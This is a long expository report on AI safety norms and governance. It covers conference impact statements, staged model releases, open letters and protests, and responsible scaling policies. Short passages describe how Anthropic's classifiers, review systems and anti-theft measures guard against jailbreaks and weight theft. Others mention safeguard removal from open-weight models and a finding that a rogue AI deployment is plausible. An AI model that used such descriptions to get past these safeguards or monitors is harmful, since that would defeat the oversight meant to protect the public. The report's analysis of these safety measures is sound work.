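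The 2020 rule followed the proposal fairly closely. Authors had to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, positive and negative, which did not count towards the page limit. Authors of very theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Separately, reviewers could refer a paper to a panel of ethics experts. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) pointed out that the instructions were short and inconsistent. The conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. GovAI published an unofficial guide with prompts and sample statements, and the conference linked to it.

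Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers they could study. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Ten per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 per cent among theory papers and 1 per cent among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had 4,337 words on topics including misuse, fairness and energy use. Across all the papers, positive words outnumbered negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

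Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements chosen at random and sorted them by topic. Efficiency was the most common topic, appearing in 30 per cent of the statements, and authors often presented it simply as a technical advantage. Bias and fairness came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, and jobs and misinformation in about 6 per cent each. Catastrophic risk was not among the topics the researchers identified. Some authors listed only benefits, and one paper stated that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

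*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), a survey of 50 researchers, helps to explain why so many statements were thin. The vast majority of respondents who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters of them believed that reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said that the thinking was the most valuable part, and 92 per cent wanted examples to follow. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

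None of these studies measured whether the requirement led anyone to change a project. In most cases it probably came too late to do so, because researchers wrote the statement for a paper they had already finished.

### Why a checklist replaced it

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Drawing on an author survey and a workshop, the 2021 programme chairs explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). The new checklist covered societal impact, limitations, data and reproducibility. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" to questions such as whether they had discussed any negative societal impacts, and a "no" was not a reason for rejection. The discussion could now go anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page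 limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that 32.9 per cent of the 2021 papers discussed societal impact, whereas 90 per cent had made some attempt a year earlier. The 2021 statements were also typically a little shorter than those of 2020. In a random sample of 231 statements, 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2 per cent had put one into practice. A few raised much graver dangers than usual, including help with making biochemical weapons.

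The ethics panel gained power. From 2021 the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The area chairs, who decided on individual papers, could in rare cases accept one on condition that its authors acted on the ethics review. Liu and colleagues could read the ethics reviews of only 50 papers. The reviews of another 215 papers, all of which were rejected, were private, so it is hard to say how often ethics decided the outcome.

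NeurIPS still requires the checklist in 2026. According to the instructions printed in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on fusion reactors, the conference rejects without review any submission that omits the checklist, but answering "no" is generally acceptable. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" on broader impacts and explains that it "did not address any negative societal impacts". This is honest, and perhaps more useful than a paragraph of standard phrases, but it falls far short of what Hecht and colleagues wanted. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls the checklist "long and tedious" and argues that such lists lead researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

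### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had been discussing publication with researchers since around the time of GPT-2. Its white paper, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work adds, what harm it might do and how much computing power it used.
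- They should also make a habit of talking about possible harms with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review those harms early, while a project can still change.
- Leaders should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
- They should have a separate panel decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish as it stands.

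Authors would learn to list fewer dangers if reviewers used those lists to decide whether to publish. The Partnership therefore wanted reviewers to reward thorough lists, and a separate panel with wider expertise to look for ways of publishing risky papers safely, such as by removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people. It also wanted the effort authors spent discussing dangers to match the size of the advance, so that those reporting a minor improvement could cite somebody else's discussion. This would have spared NeurIPS authors much of the repetition that annoyed them.

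The white paper is unusually open about how its own advice could go wrong. A list of possible misuses might guide attackers. Researchers might play down their achievements to avoid extra work, and a company might discuss minor risks to distract from those in its main business. The Partnership suggested that the field explore a body like the American board that advises on dangerous biological research, but it admitted that this board had once recommended removing parts of a study, then reversed that recommendation after seeing a revised version.

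### The case against holding back

Restriction can slow down defenders, who cannot use safety methods that are never released. People who build detectors, repair software or study bias need to work with the restricted material itself, and there are far more of them than any company will give access to. MIRI acknowledged a similar drawback when it accepted that outside researchers would lose the benefit of its insights.

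Restricting access to a model also concentrates power, because whoever holds the model chooses who may use it and will probably choose large organisations they already know. Open release has helped people whom companies tend to overlook. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), notes that developers may be able to adapt openly published language models to languages with little written text available. The report also says that outsiders with early access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering, a problem METR would recognise from its own dealings with companies. The report suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets access first.

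Laboratories also apply restraint unevenly. If one withholds a method and another publishes it a month later, the first achieves little by its restraint and loses the credit. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that a company may have good safety reasons for withholding its code or data, but that these are hard to distinguish from a wish to protect valuable technology.

Supporters of restriction can answer that most of these objections apply to permanent secrecy, and that a delay of a few months can help a lot. How useful the delay is depends on what defenders can do with the time. If the danger is a flaw in a program, its makers can fix it, and the attack then stops working on every computer that installs the update. With GPT-2, OpenAI hoped that the public would learn to be more suspicious of what it read, which is a slower process with no obvious end. A delay helps least when nobody has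 a remedy to prepare, although it may then be the only protection available.

Staged release also works badly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw access later, and users can remove the safeguards, so any staging has to happen before the weights are released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* advises developers to monitor for malicious use between stages and guard against leaks. It finds no standard length for a stage and estimates that serious research on social harms takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

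### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, fits the argument for delay much better than GPT-2 did. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave a group of companies access so that they could look for flaws in their own products first. This scheme, Project Glasswing, combined a staged release with a private warning.

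The software developer Simon Willison found the case for restricting access convincing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, was more guarded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. If Epoch AI is right, the danger from attackers was better established than the benefit to defenders, which is still a reason to keep the model away from the general public.

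The objection about power applies here as well. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* lists partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. It makes sense to start with the companies whose software most people use, and according to mythos.one, Anthropic added more than 40 further organisations and $100 million in usage credits. Even so, a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program had to hope that one of these organisations would find the flaws in their software.

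The restriction on this class of model lasted about nine weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2. Anthropic had said it did not plan to make the Preview generally available, but eventually wanted people to use models of the same class safely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass high-risk requests to a weaker model. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size until it had published all the weights, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights private and varies access by user and by request.

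### Advocacy or business?

Safety groups contributed to these norms but started few of them. OpenAI designed the staged release of GPT-2 itself, and the impact statement came from computing researchers who worried mostly about privacy, jobs and democracy. GovAI helped authors write the statements. MIRI applied its policy only to itself.

Commercial interest probably explains more of what the leading companies do now. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has a business reason to keep the weights private, and it can then hold a dangerous model back from some customers at fairly little cost. Project Glasswing also protected large companies that Anthropic would want as customers. The law played no part in the decisions of 2018 to 2021, which were all voluntary, but newer rules in California, New York and the European Union give companies another reason to be careful.

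Concern about misuse was surely sincere in many of these cases, and nobody would have thought of staging a release without it. But the norm has lasted best where it serves companies' commercial interests. At NeurIPS, where most papers had only university authors, who had little to gain from describing the harm their work might do, two thirds of papers omitted any discussion of harm as soon as the conference allowed this.

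## Open letters and public campaigns: from the 2023 pause letter to the 2025 superintelligence statement

Publication norms mainly concern people who write papers and build models. In 2023, two AI safety groups addressed a much larger audience. Each published a statement about the dangers of advanced AI, collected signatures from well-known people and promoted it to the press. One of them did so again in 2025. Open letters are not binding, so their value depends on who signs them, who reads them and what those people do afterwards.

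### Three texts

The Future of Life Institute released its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for policies including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-made media and liability for harm.

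Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, among them Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. By 5 May the institute listed 27,565. The early list included some false names because the letter leaked on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures properly.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy. More than 350 people signed at first, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their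 work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not sign, nor did Meta's leaders.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the first signers. Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute has since listed 134,015.

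| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| **Length** | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| **Demand** | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
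| **Stated purpose** | Gain time to write shared safety rules | Make severe risks easier to talk about | Show how many people oppose a rush |
| **Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic** | Not among the prominent signers | All three signed | Not among the prominent signers |

The organisers of both short statements wanted to create "common knowledge". A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who fears AI may keep quiet because they expect colleagues to laugh, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can end this silence even if it changes nobody's opinion. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that the extinction statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

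### What a demand costs

When campaigners make a specific demand, everybody can see whether it has been met. By the end of September 2023, it was clear that the companies had not paused for six months. The extinction statement made no specific demand, so when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and went on building more powerful models, nobody could accuse them of breaking their word. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that critics, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that some of the people warning about AI ran the companies and could have paused development themselves.

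But making a demand can also lose support. A researcher might fear AI and still think six months was too short, or that a pause would help the wrong companies. Others asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring the computing power used to train a model and applying the pause above some threshold, which the letter itself had not proposed.

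The institute also believed that the companies would privately welcome a pause if all of them joined it. This is plausible, since a joint pause would let them escape the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. But each company still needed a reason to trust that its rivals would stop, which an open letter couldn't provide.

Hendrycks avoided this problem. He told Roose that the center had decided against offering a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". People who disagreed about licensing, pauses or open-weight models could all sign the same 22-word statement. The drawback is that the statement gives politicians who agree with it no guidance on what to do next.

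The superintelligence statement avoids some of this by aiming its demand at future systems. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company can keep training its next model and say the prohibition doesn't apply yet. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or who would enforce the ban. Its supporters also describe it in different ways. The institute's newsletter used the word "ban" in its headline, but the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This vagueness probably helped get both Bannon and Susan Rice to sign.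 The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found that people who signed the pause letter did not necessarily want a pause. For a course at MIT, they emailed 143 early signers: the first hundred with public addresses, plus nearly everyone they could find with an MIT connection. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

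Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong request. A large majority also did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, though Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

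Signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted to draw attention to their concerns about AI. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

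Their worries went well beyond extinction and included misinformation, fraud, job losses, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies becoming more powerful than most states. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the poorly paid workers who screen violent material for technology companies. A few shared the institute's main fear. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

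This was a student project with a small and lopsided sample, and people who answer emails about a letter may differ from those who don't, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of all 27,565 signers feared extinction. It does show that some of the experts whose names made the letter credible disagreed with its central request. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". A specific demand may therefore drive away fewer signers than expected, because people will sign a text they partly dislike if they think it will get noticed. But this also makes a signature weak evidence that the signer supports the demand.

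### Present harms and future ones

The institute's notes to the pause letter cite "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, made two main objections in their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023).

Gebru and colleagues argued that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter exaggerated what AI could do. They said that writing about "powerful digital minds" encouraged people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the software for harm that companies cause. They also said the letter ignored people whom AI was already hurting, and listed exploited workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They wanted laws requiring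 companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

The institute replied that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive" and that it had supported work on both, including the EU's AI Act. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode, then called Encode Justice, that proposed three American policies to deal with both kinds of harm. It responded to the charge of hype by conceding that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already experiencing.

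Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it warns of propaganda and job losses and calls for watermarks and liability. They were right that it does not mention exploited workers or data taken without permission. Their charge of hype looks weaker now. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected in 2021. The warning about blame still holds, because companies remain responsible for a product however capable it is.

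Critics with very different interests raised similar objections. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, among critics of talk about existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), alongside Gebru, who wanted stricter rules for companies like Meta.

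A more recent critique, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), argues that none of the developments needed for an "intelligence explosion" had appeared in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea, while AI was already displacing workers and concentrating power. METR's 2026 finding that a rogue deployment was plausible makes it harder to be so confident.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

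Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this dispute in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran all three in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' news would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

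Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently make them care less about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants, and people in every group there thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

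These are good experiments, and they make one version of the distraction argument look weak, since people can read five headlines and still worry about both extinction and AI's current harms. They don't settle the version that matters most for policy. Critics fear that legislators, journalists and funders will spend their limited time and money on extinction. A parliamentary committee, for example, may have time for only one bill, even if its members worry about both problems.

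### Can campaigners change minds?

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 offers apparent evidence of how persuadable people are. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on the case for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys in a way that Kestin and Soares could match.

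Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of the ranges from 40 to 60 and from 60 to 80 per cent, so the median could rise by 20 points if only a few people in the middle moved up one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

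Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The attendees had chosen to come to an event for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask the researchers to assume unimpeded development. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the effect lasted. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study acknowledges most of these limits, and its result is probably best read as evidence about curious newcomers at one event.

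Experts seem harder to move with a short text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, out of 1,090 emailed. Each was randomly assigned one passage to read: a summary of the dangers by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. They rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people continued to the final part after the reading, roughly 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

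Field found that the experts least worried about catastrophe knew the least about AI safety research. For example, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the cause could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The experts were also less hostile than the public quarrel suggests, with 77 per cent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks, so some must have agreed with both.

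### Who pays for the poll

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public is on their side. The Future of Life Institute released an American poll with the superintelligence statement, in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. From this last figure, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people who may only have wanted somewhat stricter rules.

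Different organisations have polled different groups on the 22-word extinction statement. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about it for the AI Policy Institute, a campaigning group, and 70 per cent agreed. In 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 of the university's students, and about 40 per cent agreed. Kestin and Soares cite both results. The gap suggests that support for the statement depends a good deal on who is asked. It doesn't prove that the campaigners rigged their poll, because Harvard students are not typical voters and a year had passed. Respondents in both polls could also agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without having to give anything up.

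Independent researchers tend to ask more neutral questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and asked separately whether it requires regulation. It also asked them whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. Mentioning the loss of sovereignty makes this a fairer test of support for something like an international ban.

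Independent evidence supports the campaigners' claim that people are worried about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviewed earlier polls and found that Americans are consistently more concerned than excited about AI, though many say they are equally concerned and excited when polls offer that option. Together with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think present harms are likelier than existential ones, these results suggest broad unease about AI and majority support for some regulation, but they are much weaker evidence that people rank extinction near the top of their worries.

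### On the streets

Few people who worry about AI protest. In September 2026, Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets") profiled Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. The next day, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

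Protests in London have drawn larger crowds. PauseAI, which also campaigns on narrower issues such as Google DeepMind's safety reporting, marched there on 21 November 2026 to demand a halt to advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug led hundreds more people in a march with giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front. This march also targeted data centres, whose energy and water use worries people who may never have thought about superintelligence.

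In September 2025, small groups of activists went further, holding hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. They demanded that the companies stop racing to build ever more powerful AI, but neither company did.

Some campaigners think their message is the problem. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no link between the warnings and their own lives. The newer coalitions seem to have drawn the same lesson. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026, lists National Nurses United, Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. These groups have members who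 already turn out for other causes, which AI safety groups mostly lack. But they also have other priorities, and may lose interest in a freeze if they win job protections or limits on data centres.

### What the campaigns achieved

Nobody adopted the pause in 2023. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry". Peter Reiner, a neuroscientist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the companies had slowed down a little, but that it was impossible to know. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026, but each acted alone, more than three years after the letter.

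Most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had wanted attention, and they got a lot of it. It is harder to work out how much the letters added, because interest in AI had begun rising fast well before the pause letter. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that a sample of news sites published an average of 842 articles a month about AI in the six months after ChatGPT's release, up from 132 in the six months before. The letters must account for some of these articles, since the pause letter came out during the later six months.

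Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023 to discuss regulation, and Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that governments should intervene. The extinction statement came after both events, so it can't have caused them. The pause letter came before both and may have helped bring them about, but so may the arrival of GPT-4 and the millions of people using chatbots.

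A few effects are easier to trace. Within days of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used it to urge governments to move faster on the agency's own AI ethics principles. The institute is not a neutral source, but its claim is specific. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. This shows that she knew of the statement, but not whether she would have proposed different laws without it. *Big bang, low bar* points out that politicians had also discussed existential risk in the White House and Downing Street by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November.

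The later record is even harder to interpret. By December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, according to a *Guardian* report featured in *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's campaign to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but said that the situation required practical solutions. The calls from parliamentarians and world leaders both came after the superintelligence statement, but so did Claude Mythos Preview, and news of its hacking ability could have led a politician to the same view without any statement. No government has enacted a prohibition on superintelligence.

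The Center for AI Safety no longer avoids making demands. In 2026 it backed a petition promoted by video creators who claim more than 300 million combined subscribers. The petition, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, asks people to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which is much closer to the pause letter than to the center's one-sentence statement of 2023. The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The form asks for a postcode so that each signature can go to the signer's own representative.

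## Responsible scaling policies: promises to hold back dangerous models

The pause letter of March 2023 asked every company to stop at the same time, whatever its models could do. That September, METR proposed a policy that a company could adopt on its own. The company would keep building unless tests showed that a model was too dangerous for its safeguards, and it would promise to stop if they did. METR called this a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable. Most companies now use other names for their safety frameworks.

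### Test, compare, protect, pause

METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, developed the idea with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. It credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organisation. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy covers five things:

- **Limits:** which dangerous abilities would be too much for the company's present safeguards
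- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks
- **Evaluation:** how the company will spot early signs of a dangerous ability
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and better safeguards aren't ready
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping its word

METR's main example was help with biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build such a weapon already, and a future chatbot might provide that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the lab work. A company would therefore test its models for this ability. If a model had it, the company would need to be confident that no user could get the model to help, and that nobody could steal the weights and run the model without its restrictions. A company that couldn't prevent misuse would have to stop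 using the model, even internally. One that couldn't prevent theft would have to guard the weights as well as it could, and stop developing models with the same ability until its security improved.

Some abilities might require safeguards that nobody knows how to build. If a model could automate AI research, for example, adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that could take a long time. METR suggested that in that case a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

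METR hoped that responsible scaling policies would satisfy both people who expect AI to cause a disaster and people who think the fears are overblown. The first group should expect the tests to find dangerous abilities soon, at which point the company would stop, while the second should expect the tests to find nothing dangerous and cause little delay. But both groups have to trust the tests, and METR warned that the science of testing was very new. It wasn't sure anyone could build tests that gave reliable early warnings without constant false alarms.

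METR also saw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which could make everyone less safe. It therefore suggested an escape clause. A company could carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way of preventing that danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in any case. A month later it edited its proposal because some readers worried that people would see such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

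### Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the general idea. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

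In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. The relevant capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The test results were unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, since answering biology questions doesn't show that a model could help produce a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

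Anthropic decided to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Its plan for protecting models from misuse, which is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers. First, ordinary users would get the standard safeguards, while vetted partners with a good reason, such as safety testing, could have adjusted ones. Second, classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time. Third, a slower system would review conversations afterwards, using a cheap model to flag anything suspicious and a stronger one to analyse it. Fourth, the company would look for new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and retrain the classifiers to block them.

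Anthropic also planned dozens of measures against theft. For example, more than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and staff would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic never reached the last step, the pause. But about a week before activating ASL-3, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argues in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal one. This is reasonable, but loosening a standard days before having to meet it will make people wonder whether the company would otherwise have failed.

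### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic counts both as successes for its own policy. It may well be right, since all three tie safeguards to models' measured abilities, but Britain's technology secretary and a California state senator had also discussed responsible scaling in public by the time METR published its proposal.

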